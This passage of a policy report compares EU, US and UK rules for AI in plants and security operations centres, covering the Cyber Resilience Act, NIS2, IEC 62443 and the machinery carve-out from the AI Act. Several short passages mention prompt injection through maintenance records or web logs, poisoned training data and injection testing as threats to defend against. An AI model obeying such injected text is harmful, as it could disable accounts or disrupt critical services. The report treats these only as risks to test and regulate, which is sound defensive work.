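Most of the remaining duties come from cybersecurity law. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, their manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must also design products securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. The Act classes SIEM software as an important product, so its manufacturer needs an outside assessment unless it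 applies suitable standards. But if the vendor provides the agent only as an online service, the Act may not apply, and the vendor's duties more likely come from NIS2.

NIS2 also applies to the company that uses the agent, if the company is in a covered sector. The company must manage its security risks, including those from suppliers, and senior managers must approve the measures and oversee them. It must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Incidents can be reportable even when no attacker is involved. For example, if the agent wrongly disables the accounts that run a hospital's booking system, and the disruption is severe, the hospital may have to report the incident.

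None of these laws limits how many accounts the agent may disable or how many attacks it may miss. The company has to set any such limits in its contract with the vendor. The contract should also require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, so that the company can repeat its tests, and to let the company export the agent's logs. It should also specify who pays for mistakes. Suppose the agent costs €60,000 a year and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If a wrongly disabled account stops production at a cost of €500,000, the company bears at least €440,000 of the loss.

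### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's high-risk regime. CISA's guidance on AI in plants is voluntary. The binding duties come from sector regulators, whose rules rarely mention AI but can still apply to it.

Electricity has the strictest security rules. Under mandatory standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), owners of the more important grid control systems must document any changes and check that they have not weakened security. The standards also cover systems that control electronic access to that equipment. A SOC agent that can disable grid operators' accounts might therefore be subject to binding requirements in the US, although the EU's AI Act excludes it.

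Water suppliers face lighter rules. Those that serve more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their systems, including automated ones, and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency every five years that they have done so. The law does not require specific safeguards for an AI model that adjusts water pressure. The Transportation Security Administration has issued binding directives for critical pipelines, including on the separation of office networks from industrial ones.

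Workplace safety law applies to the robot arm and to many chemical plants. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires employers to guard dangerous machines, but a vision system needs no general government approval before sale. Plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals must also follow a written procedure before they change their technology or equipment. Replacing a conventional controller with a learned one would normally count as a change, so the plant would have to consider the effects on safety and train the operators before starting the new controller.

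Some states go further. A 2025 Montana law requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls wholly or partly, but it lets the organization using the AI decide most of what the policy contains.

Great Britain also relies on existing machinery, workplace safety and cybersecurity laws. Northern Ireland, however, follows some EU product rules under the Windsor Framework, its post-Brexit trading arrangement. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, only the machinery part of Regulation 2026/1744 applies there. Vision systems sold in Belfast, but not those sold in Manchester, will therefore have to meet the AI requirements that the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation.

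### Duties and dates

The table lists the main duties for the three products, with two American rules for comparison.

| System | Rule | Main duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vision system | Machinery Regulation | Meet safety requirements, with an outside assessment if "self-evolving" | January 20, 2027 |
| Robot vision system | New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | Match the AI Act's high-risk requirements | By August 2, 2028 |
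| Water model, if a safety component at a critical utility | AI Act, Annex III | Meet the high-risk requirements | December 2, 2027 |
| The same model, if intended for a public authority and already on the market | AI Act, transition rule | Meet the high-risk requirements | August 2, 2030 |
| SOC agent sold as software | Cyber Resilience Act | Report exploited flaws | Since September 11, 2026 |
| SOC agent sold as software | Cyber Resilience Act | Design securely and fix flaws | December 11, 2027 |
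| Networks of a covered utility or company, including its AI | NIS2 | Manage security risks and report incidents | Now, under national law |
| AI on important US grid control systems | NERC standards | Document changes and check security | Now |
| Automated systems at a US water supplier serving more than 3,300 people | America's Water Infrastructure Act | Assess risks and certify the assessment | Every five years |

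The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the AI Act.

### Standards for plants and standards for AI

IEC 62443 is the main series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. An owner first divides the plant into zones, grouping equipment with similar security needs. The connections between zones are called conduits. The owner then chooses a target security level for each zone, based on the attackers it should withstand.

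| Security level | Protects against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple methods and general skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks by people who know industrial systems |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources and strong motivation |

For the heated tank, the owner could put the PLC in one zone and the server that runs the learned model in another. The conduit between them would carry sensor readings one way and set points the other, and block any attempt to change the PLC's program. Other parts of the series cover suppliers, so the owner can ask for evidence that the server's software came from a secure development process.

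An owner may have chosen level 2 because few likely attackers understood industrial controllers. If attackers can now get some of that knowledge from AI, as NSA and its partners found in the attacks on Siemens controllers, level 3 may be the better choice.

IEC 62443 protects a model much as it protects other software. It can help stop an intruder from replacing the model's file, but the original model may itself have been trained on poisoned data. Standards from ETSI, a European standards organization, deal with such problems more directly. EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to disposal. It requires developers to protect and document their training data, models and prompts, test systems before release, and watch for changes in behavior afterwards. The standard grew out of a British government code of practice.

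CISA and its partners find that AI standards suit IT better than OT. For example, EN 304 223 calls for developers to provide security updates, but a plant may have to wait for its next planned outage to install them. A plant therefore has to combine the standards, using IEC 62443 for the network around the model, EN 304 223 for the model and its data, and functional safety standards for the harm a wrong output could cause. Where the standards conflict, as when a security update would interrupt a dangerous process, the plant should follow NIST's rule that security must not impair safety.

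## Rules for each sector or one law for all AI

Horizontal rules apply to AI in every sector, while sector rules apply to one industry or class of product. The EU's AI Act began as a mostly horizontal law, but in July 2026 lawmakers moved machinery back under its own rules. The dispute over that decision produced clear arguments for both approaches but very little evidence. On balance, the arguments favor combining the two, with one law setting common duties and sector rules setting the numerical requirements.

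### Hazards differ, but failures recur

Suppose a law required every AI-controlled machine to have a fallback that takes over within 5 seconds. The heated tank warms by about 0.04 °C in that time, so its owner would have to pay for speed the tank doesn't need. A robot arm moving at 1 meter a second could cross its cell and crush someone before the fallback took over. Supporters of sector rules conclude that people who know the process should set such limits.

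Supporters of one law reply that AI fails in similar ways wherever companies use it. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026), a paper by testing companies, argues that poor training data or missing oversight can do harm whether the AI is in a medical device, a lift or a toy. Experience in plants and SOCs mostly supports this argument. Drift affects both controllers and anomaly detectors, engineers in every industry are unable to read a large neural network line by line, and a false instruction can reach a language model through a maintenance record as well as a web log.

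These two positions are compatible. How a model fails depends mostly on the technology, but how long people have before the failure does damage depends on the process. One law could require every owner to test for drift, but only someone who knows the tank can decide whether an error of 1 degree is too much.

The same difficulty affects broad terms such as "human oversight", which the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. For a SOC agent, it might mean that an analyst approves each decision to disable an account. The tank's operator has 12 minutes to respond, which is enough time to watch and step in. Nobody can step in when a robot has to stop within half a second, so oversight there has to mean deciding who may change the camera's detection zone and who reviews its mistakes. A manufacturer has nothing definite to test until someone makes these choices.

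Companies seem to struggle with the term "human oversight". It was a recurring concern in the interviews for the white paper *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), which recommends updating the AI Act's provisions on it. Still, a vague duty at least makes manufacturers consider human oversight, and many product laws don't mention it.

### Inspectors who know machines and inspectors who know models

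Machinery already has safety rules, and inspectors who understand guards, emergency stops and the ways workers get around them. A new AI authority would have to learn all this. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies and manufacturers, makes a version of this argument in its *Q&A* (2026), which describes product laws as specifically designed to protect users and workers.

However, those inspectors may not know how to test a model, and most product laws contain no AI requirements for them to enforce. TÜV AI.Lab examined 12 of these laws and found AI-specific rules only in the machinery law. It reads those rules as covering only "self-evolving" or autonomous mobile machines, which would leave out most models that finish learning before sale. If Intertek's broader reading of "self-evolving" is right, the gap is much smaller.

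DIGITALEUROPE answers that the count of 11 describes the laws before reform and that reform would add the missing requirements, but this answer is fair only if someone writes those requirements.

Assessors are also scarce under either approach. DIGITALEUROPE cites an estimate that only about 20 of the 44 bodies that assess medical devices planned to seek approval under the AI Act. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lets existing assessors of products in Section A of the Act's Annex I check high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from July 27, 2026. But that period ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules for products apply.

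The same law has a better long-term answer, a system of codes that describe what each assessor is competent to assess. One set of codes covers the product and another covers the type of AI, so an assessor of a model that shuts down pressure equipment would have to understand both. The product codes are tied to Section A, which no longer includes machinery, so machinery law will need its own way to check that an assessor understands AI.

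### What two sets of rules would cost

Manufacturers argue that assessing one machine under two laws costs money without making it safer. DIGITALEUROPE says the maker of an industrial robot would have had to complete two procedures that "cannot be merged into one", but later in the same document it explains that Article 43(3) of the AI Act lets a product assessor cover both sets of requirements together. Its stronger point is that this joint assessment would still include overlapping requirements in full, and that few assessors were approved to carry it out.

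Estimates of the cost for one high-risk product differ by a factor of about 25.

| Estimated initial cost | Basis |
|---|---|
| €23,850 to €40,400 | European Commission, if the company can reuse its existing management systems |
| Up to €319,000 | European Commission, upper estimate |
| Nearly €600,000 | DIGITALEUROPE, for a company with 50 employees |

The first two estimates appear in ZVEI's *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026). ZVEI, which represents Germany's electrical and digital industry, thinks the real costs would be higher.

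Part of the disagreement is over whether to count the cost of setting up a quality management system, the documented procedures a company uses to control design and production. In an early version of this dispute, described in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), policy analyst Ben Mueller included that cost, and Commission staff called this "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already had such a system. An established machine builder probably has one too, so the lower estimates should fit it better than they fit a start-up.

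The highest estimate of the initial cost is also questionable because it seems to include annual operating costs. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), written by the head of DIGITALEUROPE, attributes the estimate to a study by the German AI Association and lists its parts as €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. DIGITALEUROPE then adds a separate annual cost of up to €150,000.

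DIGITALEUROPE also estimates that the two sets of rules would cost European manufacturers €31 billion over five years. If each affected company paid €600,000 at the start and €150,000 in each of the five years, it would spend €1.35 million, and

€31 billion / €1.35 million ≈ 23,000 companies

That is about 1% of Europe's 2.2 million manufacturers, and even this may be too many. British officials consulted businesses at a meeting in Belfast and could not find any Northern Ireland company that makes such machinery, according to the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a written answer to a local legislator. People at the meeting suggested that such products are rare even globally. One meeting in a small region is weak evidence, but it is a reason to doubt the €31 billion figure.

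ZVEI points out that even a modest cost can matter to a company that sells few machines. If a manufacturer sells only 20 units of a specialized machine, a cost of €40,400 adds €2,020 per unit, and €319,000 adds €15,950.

None of these figures measures how much the move to machinery law saves manufacturers. The associations promised that all the high-risk obligations would remain. If they do, a manufacturer saves only the duplicated work, which is probably a small part of the total. A manufacturer could save close to €600,000 only if many of the safety requirements disappeared too.

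Bonefeld-Dahl's most concrete example has the same weakness. Animals kept triggering a factory's safety light barriers at night and stopping production, so a manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people. It abandoned the project after seeing what the AI Act required, including technical documentation, security testing and monitoring after sale. That was a loss, since the camera would have prevented needless shutdowns. But someone could die if the camera mistook a person for an animal, so any adequate law would require much of that work. Moving the camera to machinery law would help only with requirements that machinery law already covers.

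### No data on safety

The high-risk rules for products do not yet apply, so every cost estimate is a forecast and nobody has measured whether the rules prevent injuries.

Bonefeld-Dahl writes that there is "no evidence of harm" to justify tight oversight of these sectors. That is weak reassurance if AI safety components are as rare as the people in Belfast believed. Even if 200 machines with these components had run for a year without injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 injuries a year per 100 machines, at 95% confidence. Better data may come from a study of accidents involving high-risk machinery. A contractor reported progress on it to the Commission Expert Group on Machinery (2026) in April.

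Medical devices provide the closest thing to measured costs. DIGITALEUROPE reports that when the EU replaced its device rules, certification times rose from 9–12 months to 12–24 months and costs rose by 260%. It uses these figures to warn against adding the AI Act to an already complex system. But a sector law caused these increases, so sector rules can also be slow and expensive.

### Who wanted machinery moved

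The idea had academic support before it became a political dispute. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) combined interviews with legal analysis and proposed treating products in Section A of Annex I more like those in Section B, whose manufacturers face AI requirements through the law governing that type of product. Its stated aim was to untangle overlapping laws and close loopholes, rather than to deregulate. However, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin later signed a letter against the change.

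Pressure to ease the EU's rules on industrial AI grew in early 2026. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reports that ten countries, including Germany, France and Italy, asked the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law. In the European Parliament, the center-right European People's Party (EPP) wanted a lighter regime for all industrial sectors, and the liberal Renew group wanted broad exemptions for industrial AI. In March, Parliament voted to move every product law in Section A to Section B. Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised company heads in a speech that he would push to exempt industrial AI from the "current regulatory straightjacket" where possible.

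The manufacturers' associations broadly agreed on the goal but not on the details. CECIMO's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* asked for the move to cover all sectors with existing product safety rules. VDMA, the German machine builders' association, insisted that it cover at least machinery. VDMA preferred to keep the original rules if lawmakers could not agree on a substantial simplification, because a halfway solution might create more confusion. It also asked lawmakers not to add wording on changes to essential health and safety requirements, and referred them to the requirements already in machinery law. That request is hard to reconcile with DIGITALEUROPE's assurance that the move would preserve every high-risk obligation.

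Testing bodies and consumer, medical and digital rights groups opposed the move. They warned in HOPE's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the EU would have to amend about twelve laws to restore the AI requirements, which would lead to different rules in each sector. Consumer, children's and digital rights groups argued in a second letter, BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that product laws offered nothing equivalent, so there was no duplication to remove. They also complained that lawmakers were changing the AI Act without a proper impact assessment.

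DIGITALEUROPE notes that testing companies earn more when more products need outside assessment, but its own members would pay for those assessments. The consumer and medical groups in the opposition had no such financial stake, so testing fees alone do not explain the opposition.

Unions focused on the people who work beside the machines. industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, called the deal a dangerous turning point. It fears that sector rules give the industry too much influence, and points to the 2023 negotiations on the Machinery Regulation, in which the number of machinery categories requiring outside assessment fell from 25 to six. But the industry also persuaded lawmakers to change the AI Act, so lobbying can affect a law that covers all AI too. Such a law may still be somewhat harder to weaken, because consumer groups and doctors also follow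 it.

Two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) took opposite views of the AI Omnibus. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who negotiated for Renew, said the deal was "limiting unnecessary double regulation of industrial AI" and would help companies stay competitive (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026, *AI Omnibus deal puts an end to “nudifiers”*). Hahn had wanted the same solution for more sectors, but member states refused. A week earlier, Kim van Sparrentak, who negotiated for the Greens, had warned of a "total legal vacuum" (Greens/EFA, 2026, *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right*). Van Sparrentak blamed the technology lobby and "a handful of German companies who are lagging behind", and said the delay would hurt companies that had already prepared for the AI Act.

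The compromise in May moved only machinery. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that a motion to reject it failed by 468 votes to 135, and that several groups on the right still thought the compromise did too little.

### Whether the warnings came true

TÜV AI.Lab predicted that slow lawmaking would leave a gap of 5 to 10 years without adequate AI rules, even if lawmakers began writing sector rules straight after the reform. It also warned that the rules might never come, since Parliament's proposal did not oblige anyone to write them. The final law does oblige the Commission to write them for machinery, and they must apply by August 2, 2028, the same day the AI Act's requirements start to apply to other products. If the Commission meets that deadline, machinery will not have to wait longer for AI rules than those products.

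The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) still objects to the wait. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, it describes a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognize a person and keeps no record that would explain why. Leaving machinery in Section A would not have brought the AI Act's protection sooner, because the Act's rules for that section also start in August 2028. Machinery law will require records of safety decisions for self-evolving machines from January 2027, but whether it covers this forklift depends on the same disputed term.

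ETUC has a stronger case when it asks for a timetable. If the Commission is late, the AI Act's requirements will still apply to pressure equipment, but no new AI requirements will apply to machinery. ETUC points out that standards cannot fill that gap, because they describe how to meet legal requirements and cannot create them.

The fear of fragmentation was partly justified. A supplier that sells the same person-detecting camera for robot cells and lifts may now have to follow machinery law for the robot cells and the AI Act for the lifts. Parliament had proposed that sector rules should not go beyond the AI Act, but this would still have allowed weaker rules. The final law instead requires protection for machinery to be consistent with the AI Act, which is a better safeguard.

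### Two recitals that seem to disagree

In the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, lawmakers give two explanations that are hard to reconcile. In recital 37, they write that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behavior, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack, and therefore complements product laws "without duplicating them". In recital 42, they give as one reason for moving machinery that applying the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together "might lead to overlaps".

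One way to reconcile them is to separate requirements from procedures. A test for drift does not duplicate a test of an emergency stop, but the manufacturer may still have to write two risk assessments and keep two technical files. If the duplicate paperwork was the problem, lawmakers could have merged it without excluding machinery. In recital 37, they describe tools for doing this, such as adding AI risks to a company's existing risk management, and ask the Commission to publish guidelines on these tools by August 2027. In EAKL's *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026), ETUC also called the exclusion of machinery unnecessary.

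Another explanation is that machinery differs from the other sectors. Of the 12 laws in TÜV AI.Lab's analysis, only the machinery law had any AI requirements, so an overlap was more likely for machinery than for lifts or toys. But recital 42 refers only to the "specific nature" of machinery and does not list any overlapping requirements. Hahn's account suggests that bargaining also decided which sectors were moved, since Parliament wanted to move all of them and member states accepted one.

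### Why aviation is an imperfect model

AI in civil aviation has come under sector rules from the start. Under Article 108 of the AI Act, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules, without interfering with the sector's existing authorities and procedures. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs before they enter service, so an AI component can go through the same process as the rest of the aircraft.

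It is too early to conclude from cars and aircraft that regulating AI through sector laws works. DIGITALEUROPE cites them as proof because nobody complains that AI in those sectors is inconsistently regulated. But in recital 27 of the European Union's amending regulation, lawmakers still expect such laws to include the AI requirements "in due course". They also had to correct Article 108, because the original did not amend all the aviation provisions needed to cover the requirements fully. The mistake was easy to fix, but it shows that lawmakers can miss a requirement when they transfer it from one law to another.

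Unlike machinery, aviation also has a specialized regulator that examines designs in advance. Most machinery manufacturers assess their own products and declare that they comply, though the six categories always need an outside assessment. A machine builder could therefore misapply a new AI requirement without any regulator noticing before an accident. The aviation model would suit nuclear plants or electricity grids better than packaging machines.

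### Which requirements depend on the sector

Most AI requirements have a part that any sector could use and a part that depends on the process, although much of the dispute is over the requirements as a single package.

| Requirement | What all sectors could share | What each sector has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Record inputs, outputs, commands, approvals and the model version | How much to record and how long to keep it |
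| Injection testing | Put hostile text in every field that outsiders can influence and check that it triggers no harmful action | Which fields those are and which actions matter most |
| Fallback time | The fallback must finish before harm begins | The number of seconds or hours |
| Shutdown behavior | Define a safe state and test that the system reaches it | Whether it is safe to stop |
| Incident reporting | Use one form and report failures even if no attacker was involved | Which incidents are serious enough |

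Injection testing depends least on the sector. A test written for a SOC agent would need different fields and commands to work in a plant, but the method would be the same. A controller that reads only numbers would not need the test.

The same logging rule would require far more storage for some AI systems than for others. Suppose a law required companies to keep a record of every AI decision for six months, at 1 kilobyte each. A water model that adjusts the pressure once an hour would need about 4 megabytes, while a robot controller that decides 100 times a second would need about 1.6 terabytes. A sector rule for the robot might reasonably require only the minute before and after each stop, plus a sample of normal operation.

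Shutdown behavior depends most on the sector. A robot can usually stop, while a reactor may need its cooling pumps to keep running. If a triage agent shuts down, the software should send its alerts to analysts so they don't go unread. A common rule requiring an off switch on every AI system would help in all three cases only if someone has also decided what takes over when the system is off.

Fallback time also varies enormously, but in every system someone or something must be able to notice and undo an error before it does harm. A law could require owners to show that this is possible and let each sector set the times and safety margins.

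### Common duties with sector limits

A mixed model would put the shared duties in one law and leave the limits to sector regulators. The European Union already has parts of such a model. Under its amending regulation, a high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's security requirements where the two overlap, so the company does that work only once. Lawmakers also want the Commission to request standards that combine AI requirements with those of each product law.

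The new Article 2(13) of the AI Act allows the Commission to limit a requirement in the Act where a law in Section A protects people at least as well, provided overall protection does not fall. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2, 2027. Until it does, the AI Act's requirement still applies. For machinery, by contrast, the AI requirements do not apply until the Commission adds them.

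Article 2(13) is therefore the better model for a country designing new rules. It lets sector experts replace a general requirement with a more suitable one, but leaves no gap if a regulator is late or reluctant. An industry would also find it harder to weaken its own rules, because someone has to show that the replacement protects people equally well.

The disadvantage is extra work for regulators and uncertainty for companies while they wait. VDMA proposed a simpler version, in which a more specific product law would automatically take precedence over the AI Act wherever both cover the same risk. That would avoid a separate decision for each case, but manufacturers would have to judge for themselves which risks their product law covers. A company could wrongly conclude that a general duty to make controls reliable also covers poisoned training data. A public list of equivalent requirements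 would take longer but be safer.

SOC agents are the hardest case for a mixed model, because most companies that use them have no sector regulator to set limits. One law for all AI can leave the same gap. The AI Act's requirements are general, but they apply only to listed products and uses, and a security agent that disables accounts is usually on neither list.

A common minimum could instead depend on how much the AI is allowed to do. An assistant that only summarizes alerts would need little regulation, while an agent that can disable accounts at a hospital or a water utility would need logs, tests against prompt injection and a proven way to reverse its actions. If no regulator had set limits, the company using the AI would have to set its own, write down the reasons and show them to the authority that already supervises its cybersecurity. The company could still choose weak limits, but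 after a failure an investigator could compare them with what the company knew when it chose them.
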